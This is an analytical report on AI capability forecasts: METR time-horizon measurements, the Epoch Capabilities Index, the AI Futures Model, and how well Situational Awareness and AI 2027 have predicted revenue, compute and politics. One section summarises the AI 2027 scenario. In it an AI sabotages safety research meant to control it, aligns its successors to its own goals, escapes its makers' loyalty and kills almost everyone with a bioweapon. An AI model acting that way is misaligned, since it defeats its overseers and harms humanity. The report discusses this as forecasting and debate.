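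A second version of their model gives each task its own difficulty and accounts for an AI's tendency to get the same result when it repeats a task. If attempts were independent, about 60% of the sets of attempts would be all passes or all failures, but 83% were. Both versions beat the baseline at predicting results on tasks that weren't used to fit them, on all 12 scores that Nguyen and Fithian computed. Much of the improvement came from AIs with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes.

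They don't dispute the exponential growth. When they plotted ability directly, without converting it to minutes, and rescaled it, the points almost coincided with METR's. So the trend in ability looks sound, but the conversion to human time is shaky. A forecast needs that conversion because its threshold is in hours. None of METR's 228 tasks is longer than 30 hours, so nobody knows whether f is flat or steep between there and 167 hours, which is one month of work. An AI that can do month-long tasks would arrive earlier than the table above suggests if f is flat, and later if it is steep.

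In *BRIDGE*, Liu, Gala and colleagues (2026) estimated the difficulty of tasks from AI results alone, then converted difficulty into the time the tasks would take humans. Across several benchmarks, they found that the length of tasks AI could complete doubled about every six months. Because they calibrated the conversion with METR's timings, their result is stronger evidence for the trend than for the task lengths themselves.

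A task's length also depends on who does it. METR's testers were new to each task, like a contractor on the first day. When METR had contractors fix problems in its own code, they took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. By that ratio, a 16-hour task on METR's scale would take someone already familiar with the work about one to three hours.

This may explain most of a gap that Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, cites as evidence against the charts. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports how often the company's agents completed its research tasks without help. Between March and October 2026, their success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. OpenAI's internal 50% horizon in October was therefore probably under four hours, whereas METR had put a leading model's at 16 hours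 or more that spring. If OpenAI's time estimates are for its own researchers, METR's ratio implies a gap of about that size.

The pace is harder to judge. METR's formula, applied to OpenAI's four percentages, gives roughly two doublings of task length in seven months, close to METR's recent trend. Naam looks at the tasks that agents complete 80% of the time and finds much slower growth from June to October than the charts imply. Four percentages and a few months of data are too little to settle how fast task length is growing, but a company that wants reliable work has more reason to care about Naam's 80% threshold than METR's 50%.

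### When METR ran out of tasks

On May 8, 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to the plot, the last model it added before a six-month gap. The Decoder reported METR's estimate as at least 16 hours, with a 95% interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. Only five of the 228 tasks were that long. When an AI passes nearly every task, there are too few failures to fit the curve reliably, so the task length at which it would succeed half the time can lie almost anywhere beyond the data. METR marked all measurements above 16 hours as unreliable.

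In February, METR (2026) had already described the enlarged set of tasks as nearly saturated. Longer tasks are hard to build and even harder to time. METR had human timings for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more. To time a one-month task properly, it would have to pay several experts for a month each, knowing that some would fail.

Forecasters could turn to the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI, which doesn't need human timings. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method. They assume that a model's score on a benchmark follows

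score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and a sets how quickly scores rise with capability. A model with C equal to D scores 50%. Two models that never took the same test can still be compared through other models that took both tests, so old benchmarks can wear out and new ones replace them without breaking the series. With 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, Ho and colleagues put GPT-4 at 1.60 and GPT-5 at 2.65. The leading models gained about 0.55 a year. The published index uses the same method with larger numbers.

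The drawback is that the unit has no meaning outside the index. Ho and colleagues projected a capability of about 4.4 by October 2028, but an employer can't tell from that number whether such an AI could replace a programmer. To make it interpretable, they converted capability, C, back into METR's time horizon in minutes, using the formula e^(3.69C − 4.58). By this formula, a year's progress multiplies the horizon by 7.6, which means it doubles about every four months. For October 2028 they obtained a horizon of 17 weeks, with a 95% interval from 2.6 to 30 weeks. But they had fitted the conversion to models with horizons of a few hours at most, so this forecast also suffers from the lack of long tasks.

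A single number also hides differences between skills. Claude models did better than expected from the index on a coding benchmark and worse on one that used images. Epoch AI later found that progress had accelerated on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, where companies can train models by trial and error because a computer can check the answers.

METR resumed its own series on November 20 with *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which reported on a new set of tests. These include much longer tasks and some that call for judgment, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some abilities were still growing exponentially, but when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful.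 That matters for the forecasts that follow, which depend on AI doing research as well as writing code.

### What happens in *AI 2027*

Kokotajlo wrote *AI 2027* with Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean and Scott Alexander. In the AXRP interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland summarizes the plot. A fictional American company, OpenBrain, builds AI that keeps getting better at coding, and by early 2026 this AI speeds up progress in AI software to 1.5 times what people could achieve alone. In early 2027, with coding almost fully automated, China steals the company's model. Over the rest of the year each generation of AI speeds up research on the next, until OpenBrain has superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best humans at every cognitive task.

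Staff find signs that the AI is sabotaging research meant to keep it under control. An employee leaks the evidence to the *New York Times*, and a committee of officials and executives votes on whether to slow down. The story then has two endings. If the committee votes to race on, the AI designs its successors to share its goals, and robots build more robots through 2028. A deal between the United States and China then puts both countries' AIs, neither of which is loyal to its makers, in control of new hardware. In 2030 the AI kills almost everyone with a biological weapon. If the committee votes to slow down, the company switches to a safer design and keeps control, but its lead is only a few months, so it can't be sure the fix has worked. The writers thought the race ending more likely, and Lifland says they tried and failed to write a realistic ending in which humanity had a comfortable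 margin.

The 2027 date was roughly Kokotajlo's median when the group began writing in early 2024, so it did not come from METR's trend, which was published a year later. He thought that models were already very good at most things except long tasks, and that companies mainly needed to train them for those. His median had moved somewhat later by the time the story was published, but shifting the story to 2028 would have taken a lot of rewriting. The group calculated computing power early and used the results directly in the story, but it did the timelines calculation late, and Lifland says this mostly explained the group's reasoning.

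### A curve that reaches infinity

That late calculation extended METR's trend to a "superhuman coder", a slightly more demanding milestone than the Automated Coder in the group's later work. In June 2025 the blogger titotal criticized it in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, mainly objecting to one of the model's growth curves, in which each doubling of the time horizon takes 10% less time than the one before.

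If each doubling of the horizon takes 10% less time than the one before, and the first takes T months, infinitely many doublings take only T / (1 − 0.9), or 10T, months. With a first doubling of 4.5 months, the horizon becomes infinite after 45 months, wherever it started. An AI with a one-hour horizon reaches 2,000 hours, about a working year, in about 31 months. An AI with a one-second horizon, 3,600 times shorter, gets there only ten months later. With a constant doubling time, the delay would be more than four years. The forecast therefore depends mostly on the choice of curve and hardly at all on the measured horizon of today's AI. titotal argued that the writers had given little justification for the curve's shape and that it fitted METR's past measurements poorly.

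Kokotajlo and Lifland replied that titotal had found some real mistakes, most of which they would fix, but that superhuman coders by 2027 remained a serious possibility. They also defended the upward bend. An AI that can do everything people can do has no longest task, so its horizon is in principle infinite, and a trend with a constant doubling time would never reach it. Kwa and colleagues make the same observation about AGI. This is a good argument that the trend must bend eventually, but it doesn't show that the bend had started by 2025 or that 10% per doubling is the right amount. METR had found that a plain exponential fitted its data much better than a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date.

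### Inside the AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Model, which the AI Futures Project published in December 2025, ties the time horizon to effective compute instead of the calendar. A forecaster chooses the horizon that an Automated Coder would need, and the model calculates how much effective compute that horizon requires. It then simulates how quickly the leading company reaches that amount, given trends in computing power and in the number of human researchers. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) describes the model and how it has changed since.

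In that simulation, AI speeds up research. It combines human programmers and AI agents into a single quantity, coding labor, which grows as AI improves. AI also gains "research taste", the skill of choosing which experiments to run. More labor and better taste produce better algorithms, which raise effective compute, which improves the AI again. The effect is small at first, and progress looks exponential until AI nears the Automated Coder milestone, when growth speeds up. The simulation then continues to the Superhuman AI Researcher, which can take over AI research from people, then to AI that beats top experts at virtually everything, and finally to superintelligence. An early version left out the time needed to retrain a model with each new algorithm, and adding it slowed these later stages somewhat.

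Many of the inputs are judgment calls. In April 2026 Kokotajlo and colleagues reported that Kokotajlo had cut the horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need, at 80% reliability, from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At his doubling time of four months, that change moves the forecast about six months earlier. Opus 4.6 had an 80% horizon of little more than an hour, so reaching a working year would take about 11 doublings, or until late 2029 at a constant pace. His median is mid-2028, more than a year sooner, and most of that difference must come from doublings that get faster, either because the trend bends or because AI helps with the research. titotal's objection still applies to that part of the forecast, and Lifland and colleagues admit that people disagree strongly about the bend and that an Automated Coder may not correspond to any finite horizon.

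In August they therefore added an alternative, which they now prefer, based on "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at a leading company. The simple version assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's estimates were an uplift of 2 in August 2026, a doubling time of five months for uplift minus one, and an uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder. Uplift minus one must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the forecast for an Automated Coder is May 2028.

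This threshold is easier to defend than a number of years, but present uplift is surprisingly uncertain. Kokotajlo treated 1.04 as something like a lower bound. That figure came from a METR study whose results METR thought were too low. In an April survey, Anthropic's employees estimated their own speedup at a factor of about 4. If the other two numbers stay the same, an uplift of 1.04 would delay the Automated Coder to spring 2030, and an uplift of 4 would bring it forward to September 2027.

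A third method uses revenue. The leading AI company's annual revenue has risen tenfold for every 15 points on the ECI, so the forecaster guesses how much the leading company would earn when it first has an Automated Coder and works backward to the ECI score that revenue implies. Each forecaster then decides how much weight to give the three methods and adjusts the result for whatever the model leaves out, such as a shortage of training data. All the dates assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development.

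Kokotajlo was struck that the three methods gave him nearly the same date, and this made him somewhat more confident. He had sensibly guessed the parameters before calculating the results. But one person with one picture of AI progress made all three sets of guesses, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if three people had each made one.

In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) tested the model against METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Their *Q3.5 Timelines Update* took the assessment to mean that AI had sped up overall progress to 1.7 times its historical rate. Even Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive, had given less than a 4% chance of so large a speedup by then. The group kept the model but discarded every simulation that didn't match the new figure. In the remaining simulations, the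 median date for the Superhuman AI Researcher was February 2027. The date moved later when the simulations also had to match a smaller, 1.2-fold speedup in May.

Filtering is a reasonable way to update a forecast quickly, but it makes the result depend heavily on the few simulations that fit. The group hadn't established why the model's prediction had been wrong, so it couldn't know whether those simulations had reached 1.7 for the right reasons. The group's simpler extrapolations, which don't use the filter, put the same milestone between mid-2027 and mid-2028.

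## How accurate have the forecasts been?

The dates in *Situational Awareness* and *AI 2027* are still about a year away, but both also made shorter-term predictions that people can already check. Both have been accurate on most of the technical and commercial predictions and much less accurate on politics.

### Scoring *Situational Awareness*

Individual bloggers compiled most of the existing scorecards. AGI Friday's *Retrospective Book Review* covers roughly the first year, and *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (Dubach, 2026) continues to mid-2026. Each blogger chose which predictions to grade, so company statements and official figures are better evidence where they exist.

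| Category | Prediction | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power | Largest cluster has 100,000 H100-equivalents in 2024 and 1 million in 2026 | Right for 2024; behind by mid-2025 |
| Benchmarks | Models master a graduate-level science test within "a generation or two" | Right |
| Electricity | Power is the tightest limit, and natural gas can relieve it | Mostly right, but new gas plants take longer than he assumed |
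| Revenue | One company earns $100 billion a year from AI by mid-2026 | Probably somewhat early |
| Investment | $150 billion worldwide in 2024, $500 billion in 2026 | On track in 2025 |
| Politics | Government AGI project by 2027 or 2028, with merged companies and allied democracies | Little sign of it by mid-2026 |

Computing power matters most to Aschenbrenner's argument, but companies keep much of the data on it secret. Meta and xAI both said they had built clusters of about 100,000 H100s around 2024. His trend implied about 300,000 by mid-2025, two to three times as many as any company was known to have used in one training run. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that no leading company had yet trained a model with substantially more computation than GPT-4.5, which was then a year old, but they stressed that they were very unsure. Aschenbrenner's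 trend implied that the computation used in the largest training run would roughly triple in that year.

Models kept improving anyway. Epoch AI attributes the acceleration it found to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. AGI Friday asks whether Aschenbrenner would be vindicated if the jump in ability came when he predicted but was due entirely to unhobbling. He would have the date right but deserve less credit for his method, because his five orders of magnitude don't include unhobbling.

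Aschenbrenner's most accurate predictions were about benchmarks. When he published his essay in June 2024, the leading score on GPQA Diamond, a science test for graduate students, was about 60%. By May 2026, according to Dubach, GPT-5 had scored 88% and a Gemini model 94%. Aschenbrenner also expected models to beat people with PhDs at "raw problem-solving smarts" by about 2026. Benjamin Todd reports in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026) that models reached 94% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by September 2026. OpenAI released its first reasoning model three months after the essay. Aschenbrenner had worked there until that spring, so inside knowledge may have helped him, although Dubach says that even people at the AI companies didn't yet agree about reasoning models.

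Aschenbrenner expected one company's AI revenue to reach about $10 billion a year by early 2025, and Microsoft's chief executive said in January 2025 that Microsoft's had reached $13 billion. Aschenbrenner also expected a single company to reach $100 billion by mid-2026. By Todd's count, OpenAI and Anthropic reached that figure together in July. If they earned equal amounts, each was one doubling short, or six months behind on Aschenbrenner's trend, which is a small error for a forecast of roughly fiftyfold growth. OpenAI's revenue alone grew from $2 billion a year in February 2024 to about $20 billion at the end of 2025, doubling about every six and a half months.

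Investment also grew about as fast as he expected. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend about $320 billion on capital expenditure in 2025, while his figures imply about $270 billion for AI worldwide that year. Some of the $320 billion was not for AI, but the total also omits every other company. Dubach also cites AMD's repeated forecast of a $400 billion market for AI chips in 2027, which is weak evidence because it is AMD's own prediction about a year that has not happened yet.

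Power did become a bottleneck. Meta ordered ten gas plants for a data center in Louisiana, and Microsoft and Chevron joined a five-gigawatt gas project in West Texas. Dubach lists these projects under Aschenbrenner's prediction about the Marcellus shale, but those gas fields are around Pennsylvania, so the projects support only the general claim about gas. Aschenbrenner's two-year estimate for building gas plants and his claim that the obstacles were self-made look less accurate. Manufacturers of large gas turbines had sold their production through 2027, and some buyers faced waits of up to six years, which deregulation would not shorten much.

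Aschenbrenner's forecast for electricity use may also have been too high. He expected AI alone to use 5% of US electricity in 2026. The US Department of Energy estimated that all data centers used 4.4% in 2023 and would use between 6.7% and 12% by 2028. Adding his 5% to the 2023 share would put the total in the middle of the department's 2028 range two years early.

Aschenbrenner's forecasts about politics were his least accurate. The Trump administration compared its Genesis Mission, ordered in November 2025, to the Manhattan Project, but the mission put national laboratories to work on AI for science and did not merge the AI companies. Congress has not appropriated trillions of dollars, and no coalition of democracies has formed to build AGI. Aschenbrenner expected tighter security, but in 2025 the administration scrapped a rule limiting chip exports and agreed to let Nvidia sell more powerful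 chips to China. Some of his deadlines run to 2028, so he could still be right.

Aschenbrenner warned against building AI data centers in the Gulf, asking whether anyone would "do the Manhattan Project in the UAE" and expecting the answer to be no. The US government ignored the warning and later approved large chip sales to the UAE and Saudi Arabia. Dubach also credits Aschenbrenner with foreseeing the data centers, though he was warning against them rather than predicting them.

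### How the *AI 2027* dates moved

*AI 2027*'s writers mostly expected AGI to arrive after 2027, although the scenario is often remembered as predicting it for that year. Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând*, a Romanian news article, quotes Kokotajlo as saying that their estimates were already later than 2027 when they published. Lifland and colleagues recalled in August 2026 that Lifland's median estimate for the arrival of a superhuman coder had been 2030. The group's own model gave December 2028.

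| Date of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AGI (Kokotajlo), superhuman coder (Lifland) | Somewhat after 2027 | 2030 |
| Winter 2025–26 | Automated Coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | End of 2028 | About 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

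The milestones change partway down the table. The Superhuman AI Researcher should arrive after the Automated Coder, so the November and winter forecasts differ by more than the gap between their listed years.

The move to later dates in December 2025 attracted a lot of attention. News reports gave the early 2030s for autonomous coding and 2034 for superintelligence, while tportal's *AI bi mogao biti 'posljednja tehnologija koju će čovječanstvo izgraditi'* gave Kokotajlo's own rough estimate of 2030. Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of AI forecasts, wrote in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed* that AGI "ain't actually coming in 2027" and that Kokotajlo now agreed it probably wouldn't arrive this decade. He read too much into the change, because a median of about 2030 still leaves a real chance of earlier dates. Kokotajlo and colleagues moved their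 medians earlier again within months.

In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo graded their scenario's predictions for 2025. They compared the actual pace of change on each measure with the predicted pace, and estimated that progress averaged about 65% of the scenario's pace. At that rate, an event the scenario placed 20 months after publication would happen after about 31 months. The scenario has AI advance from automated coding to superintelligence over the course of 2027, which would instead take from late 2027 to mid-2029.

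The average covers very different results. OpenAI's revenue came in slightly above the predicted $18 billion. Its valuation reached $500 billion in October 2025, four months later than predicted. AI 2027 predicted a score of 85% by mid-2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, but the best model got 74.5%. The forecasters also lowered their estimate of how much AI was helping programmers at the start of the forecast, so by the end of 2025 that help had only reached the level they originally thought it had started from. Time horizons grew at 104% of the pace in the forecasters' model but only 66% of the pace in a graph they had published by mistake.

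The writers graded their own predictions. Counting every prediction equally gives a mean of 75%, but they preferred to average by category, which gave a lower figure. By July, with more data, they had raised their estimate to about 75%.

*AI 2027*'s weakest predictions resembled Aschenbrenner's. It predicted that China would merge its AI companies' work into a national effort in mid-2026, but by August the writers had seen no sign of this. They said their biggest error was in predicting public attention to AI, though they suspected they had picked a poor survey question to measure it. On the technical side, they had expected Chinese models to be about six months behind the leading American ones, and one index suggested a gap of about four months.

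A good forecaster can make large revisions, because someone who is very uncertain should move a long way when strong evidence arrives. But forecasters should not move in a direction they could have predicted, because they could then have moved already. Kokotajlo's median went later and then earlier, so at least he wasn't correcting the same error every time. The November revision casts more doubt on the model, because Lifland and colleagues had published a new version less than three months earlier, and under that version the evidence that changed their minds was very unlikely.

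### What METR found at Anthropic

That evidence came mainly from METR's study of how much AI had sped up research at Anthropic. METR worked on the study from August 12 to October 29, 2026, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), and published it on November 5. METR saw test scores for unreleased models, data on training and computing power, and internal surveys, and interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees.

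METR used Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index to compare how fast Anthropic's models improved before and after October 2025. The later rate was 1.9 times the earlier one (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), so a year of work produced about two years of progress at the old pace.

Unreleased models raised the estimate. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three whose training ended between July and October. Anthropic itself had estimated 1.7 without the newest models. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi acknowledges that, with only public models, a skeptic could argue that one unusually strong model, Claude Mythos, had caused a single jump and that the pace had otherwise not changed. The unreleased models make that argument much harder to defend.

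METR judged that the pace on well-specified tasks was about twice the historical rate, but it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times, a wider range than the statistical one. Anthropic's index uses tasks that are easy to check, where models may be improving faster than elsewhere. The earlier period may also have been unusually slow, which would make any return to normal look like an acceleration.

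METR attributed "perhaps ≈80%" of the current acceleration to AI's help with research, but said that other causes had probably played a large role in late 2025. It was confident that training computation had not started growing faster. Staff told METR that AI was mostly assisting them, not doing research independently.

The 80% is a judgment that outsiders can't reconstruct. In informal polls on Slack, Anthropic's employees estimated that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR considered this very weak evidence, because people answered quickly and a faster employee doesn't make the whole company equally fast. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses that staff working four times as fast would speed up AI progress by only 1.75 times. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, respondents said that AI tools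 had made them three times as fast but had raised the value of their work by only 1.4 to 2 times.

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies go faster. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions but found it hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the work. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors might welcome news of rapid progress. METR takes no payment for its evaluations, although AI companies give it free access to models, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. METR's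 independence makes the conclusion more credible, but readers still have to trust METR about the evidence Anthropic removed.

Lifland and colleagues used a 1.7-fold speedup in their model, which is about what you get by counting 80% of the increase from 1 to METR's central estimate of 1.9. That estimate moved Lifland's median by about three years. If the true acceleration is 1.3, the low end of METR's range, the same calculation gives 1.24. That is within the range of 1.15 to 1.3 that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected for 2026, according to thezvi.

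All the *AI 2027* writers who took part in the November update now think a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028. They calculate that the speedup from AI is five months ahead of the scenario, although in August they judged overall progress to be behind it. thezvi thinks people should have revised their forecasts earlier, because Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing the acceleration for months. Anthropic had estimated its speedup at a factor of 1.5 or more about six weeks before METR's report. But a company's account of its own progress is weaker evidence than an outside review, so it was reasonable to revise forecasts further after METR confirmed Anthropic's account.

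METR saw no bottleneck that would clearly stop further progress in the next 12 months. But its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times during the study, and it said it was not confident in the latest one. A forecast for 2027 depends heavily on that view.

### Who came closest?

Todd's October 2026 article compares 18 months of forecasts from several groups. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualized revenue by the end of 2026, but the companies passed that by July. Todd is more bullish than most, yet he predicted a FrontierMath score of only 32% by the end of the year.

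The ranking of these groups makes sense if the main question was whether fast growth would continue. Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions where the safest guess is often that little will change, and that habit leads to errors when a quantity doubles every few months. Company leaders could see unreleased models and decide how much to spend on the next ones. They also had reasons to sound optimistic, so their good record over 18 months of rapid growth doesn't show that they would have noticed a slowdown.

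Forecasters have underestimated some measures and overestimated others. Lifland and Kokotajlo cite a survey in which respondents expected only about half the revenue that AI companies went on to earn in 2025. The same respondents expected a score of 88% on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, by the end of the year, but the best model reached 81%.

Almost everyone was unsure whether AI would speed up AI research. In *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), METR asked for the probability that the growth rate of effective compute would triple by 2029. The median expert said 20% and the median superforecaster 8%. METR's findings at Anthropic make the superforecasters' 8% look low, but they don't settle the question, because a doubling in benchmark progress at one company is a different measure. In spring 2026, Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* considered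 whether AI was making Anthropic's researchers much faster and concluded that this probably didn't explain the recent jump.

### What a good record can prove

A forecaster who correctly predicts revenue, investment and test scores has understood the trends better than people who expected a plateau. Many objections to *Situational Awareness* were that money, power or data would run out before 2027, and each year of growth weakens those objections.

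But the same results are little help in working out where the threshold for AGI is. Two people could agree on every cluster, revenue figure and exam score for 2026 and still disagree by years about when AGI will arrive, and no score on GPQA Diamond would settle their disagreement. METR's findings are more relevant, because an AI that speeds up research is closer to AGI than one that passes exams, but that speedup is much harder to measure than an exam score.

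The predictions are not independent either. Better models bring in revenue, which pays for chips and power plants, which make better models. Ten predictions about this cycle can therefore come true for one reason. If n predictions have an average correlation of ρ with each other, they carry about as much information as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With ten predictions and a correlation of 0.8, that comes to 1.2. A scorecard with ten correct entries may be only slightly better evidence than a scorecard with one. The political predictions are useful partly because they depend less on this cycle, and they are the ones that mostly failed.

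Selection can also make forecasters look more skilled than they are. If 200 people publish bold forecasts and each has a 5% chance of looking right through luck, about ten will look right, and they will get the interviews. This is less of a problem for Aschenbrenner's forecasts and *AI 2027*, which were famous before most of their predictions came due, than for forecasts that readers discovered afterward. Selection still affects which of their predictions people remember.

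AGI will also arrive only once, if at all. Weather forecasters can check whether it rains on about 30% of the days when they give a 30% chance, but nobody can do this for AGI. Even the outcome at the end of 2027 will be weak evidence for choosing between similar forecasts. Suppose one forecaster gives a Superhuman AI Researcher a 60% chance of arriving that year and another gives it 45%. If it arrives, the result favors the first by only 4 to 3, and if it doesn't, the result favors the second by about as little. An arrival would favor the first forecaster by 12 to 1 over someone who had said 5%.

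## Why do safety researchers disagree about these forecasts?

A forecast's early accuracy doesn't show how far away AGI is, so safety researchers who accept the same trends can still disagree about where they lead. They also disagree about a separate question, whether anyone should publish such forecasts. When *Situational Awareness* came out, one writer on a safety forum agreed with much of its evidence and its timeline, and was using them to plan, but suspected that Aschenbrenner wanted to bring about the future he was predicting.

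### How far can AI research run ahead of everything else?

*AI 2027*'s writers expect AI to start improving itself in a loop within two to ten years. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* explains why they don't expect the rest of society to slow the loop. It argues that the first users of a better AI are the companies that built it, which face little regulation and know how to use it. Their research speeds up, so the next AI is better still. By the time slow-moving industries matter, it argues, the companies will have a superintelligence that can help overcome obstacles there too, for example by persuading bureaucracies to cut red tape.

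In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), which the Knight First Amendment Institute published twelve days after *AI 2027*, Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan and his co-author Sayash Kapoor distinguish between inventing AI methods, turning them into products, and getting people and organizations to adopt those products. They expect the large economic effects to take decades because each stage has its own limits on how fast it can happen. They also call electricity and the internet "normal", so they don't use the term to mean unimportant.

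Some readers took this as a prediction that AI would stop improving, and interest in the essay surged after OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed people. Narayanan and Kapoor replied in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that capabilities could keep advancing rapidly and the effects would still be gradual. They wrote that, by the same logic, a breakthrough tomorrow shouldn't make anyone more skeptical of their view. Their position is consistent, but it means most news from AI companies can't be evidence against it, so the better test is how quickly people put AI to use.

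The two sides cite different numbers on how quickly people adopt AI. In passages that AI Futures Project quotes, Narayanan and Kapoor describe about 50 kinds of software that predict people's behavior or outcomes, such as criminal risk, and report that most still use decades-old statistical methods. One hospital tool for detecting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, did well in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in practice. AI Futures Project answers that the boldest adopters, not the most careful ones, determine how fast AI spreads. It cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without their institutions' involvement. Narayanan and Kapoor, who prefer to measure adoption by hours of use, report that 40% of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, but that it accounted for at most 3.5% of working hours.

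The early steps of the acceleration argument require only that AI companies adopt AI quickly, which METR's study of Anthropic suggests they do. The later steps, in which AI transforms whole industries, require much more. The figure for doctors is weak evidence for these later steps, because a hospital changes little when a doctor checks a treatment plan with a chatbot.

Safety researchers also disagree about how quickly AI can learn from real-world experience. Narayanan and Kapoor note that a program taught itself superhuman chess in hours, while self-driving cars took over two decades because mistakes on real roads are dangerous. The AI Futures Project replies that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, so the real limit is how much an AI learns from each example, which could improve. Human learning is evidence that faster learning is possible, but not that AI companies are close to achieving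 it.

The normal-technology camp has since paid more attention to self-improvement. In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor said it wasn't central to their view, because an AI can't remove external bottlenecks by improving its own design. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announce STABL, a research organization that will measure progress toward self-improvement. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they see a "growing chasm" between tasks whose results are easy to check and open-ended ones. When leading AI agents produced research papers for one of their evaluations, expert reviewers rejected them. The evidence is still thin, since the August 2026 essay on open-ended research in AI as Normal Technology's *At a glance* rests on two case studies. But METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, which is also consistent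 with a gap on open-ended tasks.

Both camps care whether AI can do open-ended research. In their joint statement, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Asterisk, November 2025), the *AI 2027* team accepts that automating one part of AI research leaves another part as the bottleneck. Dramatic acceleration therefore requires AI that can also choose what to investigate and judge the results. If agents' papers start to pass review, the normal-technology view will be harder to defend. Narayanan and Kapoor, who hold that view, concede in the statement that they are more likely to be wrong if self-improvement happens.

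The statement came from a workshop in July 2025, where participants from both camps spent two days looking for strong disagreements about the near future and found none. They all thought AI might match or beat experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028. None would be very surprised if AI still couldn't reliably book a flight at the end of 2029. They also agreed that "strong AGI", which can do virtually everything people can do, faster and more cheaply, would probably not arrive before 2029. Kokotajlo's median estimate was 2030, Thomas Larsen's was 2033 and Lifland's was 2035.

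That agreement has weakened. In November 2026, the *AI 2027* team moved its forecast for AI that can take over AI research earlier, to 2027, so the camps now disagree about the next year or two, which at least makes the dispute easier to settle.

### Is a scenario evidence?

Marcus objects to both the form of *AI 2027* and its predicted date. He called it "a work of fiction, not a work of science" and said the reasoning behind its claim about superhuman AI was thin. He granted that events could go exactly as described, but thought it very unlikely.

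*AI 2027*'s writers agree that its exact story is unlikely. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Scott Alexander suggested reading it as an "80th percentile fast scenario" instead of a median forecast. Lifland told AXRP that the team tried to get the main points right and then filled in details it knew were unlikely. The team gave the particular goals of the AI in the story a probability of perhaps 10% or 20%. He argued that a story made up only of the most likely event in each month would also be unrealistic, because it would contain too few surprises. An extraordinary event with a 3% chance of happening each month has a 67% chance of happening at least once in three years.

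This is a good answer to the complaint that the story is improbable, since every detailed scenario is improbable, but it doesn't answer the complaint that the reasoning is thin. The strength of the reasoning depends on the growth curves behind the story. Vivid details can make a forecast more convincing without making it more likely, and Marcus is right to worry about readers who confuse the two.

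Kokotajlo's earlier scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like*, is some evidence that the method can work. He wrote it in 2021, before ChatGPT. Alexander considers it a garbled but basically reasonable history of the four years that followed. The scenario's errors included dating American chip restrictions to 2024 instead of 2022 and expecting a rise in AI-generated propaganda that didn't happen. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor call its technical predictions eerily accurate, but say that its social predictions mostly pointed in the wrong direction, which Kokotajlo conceded. *AI 2027* has had similar results so far. The method may therefore be better at predicting what AI can do than how governments will respond, although those responses make up much of the story.

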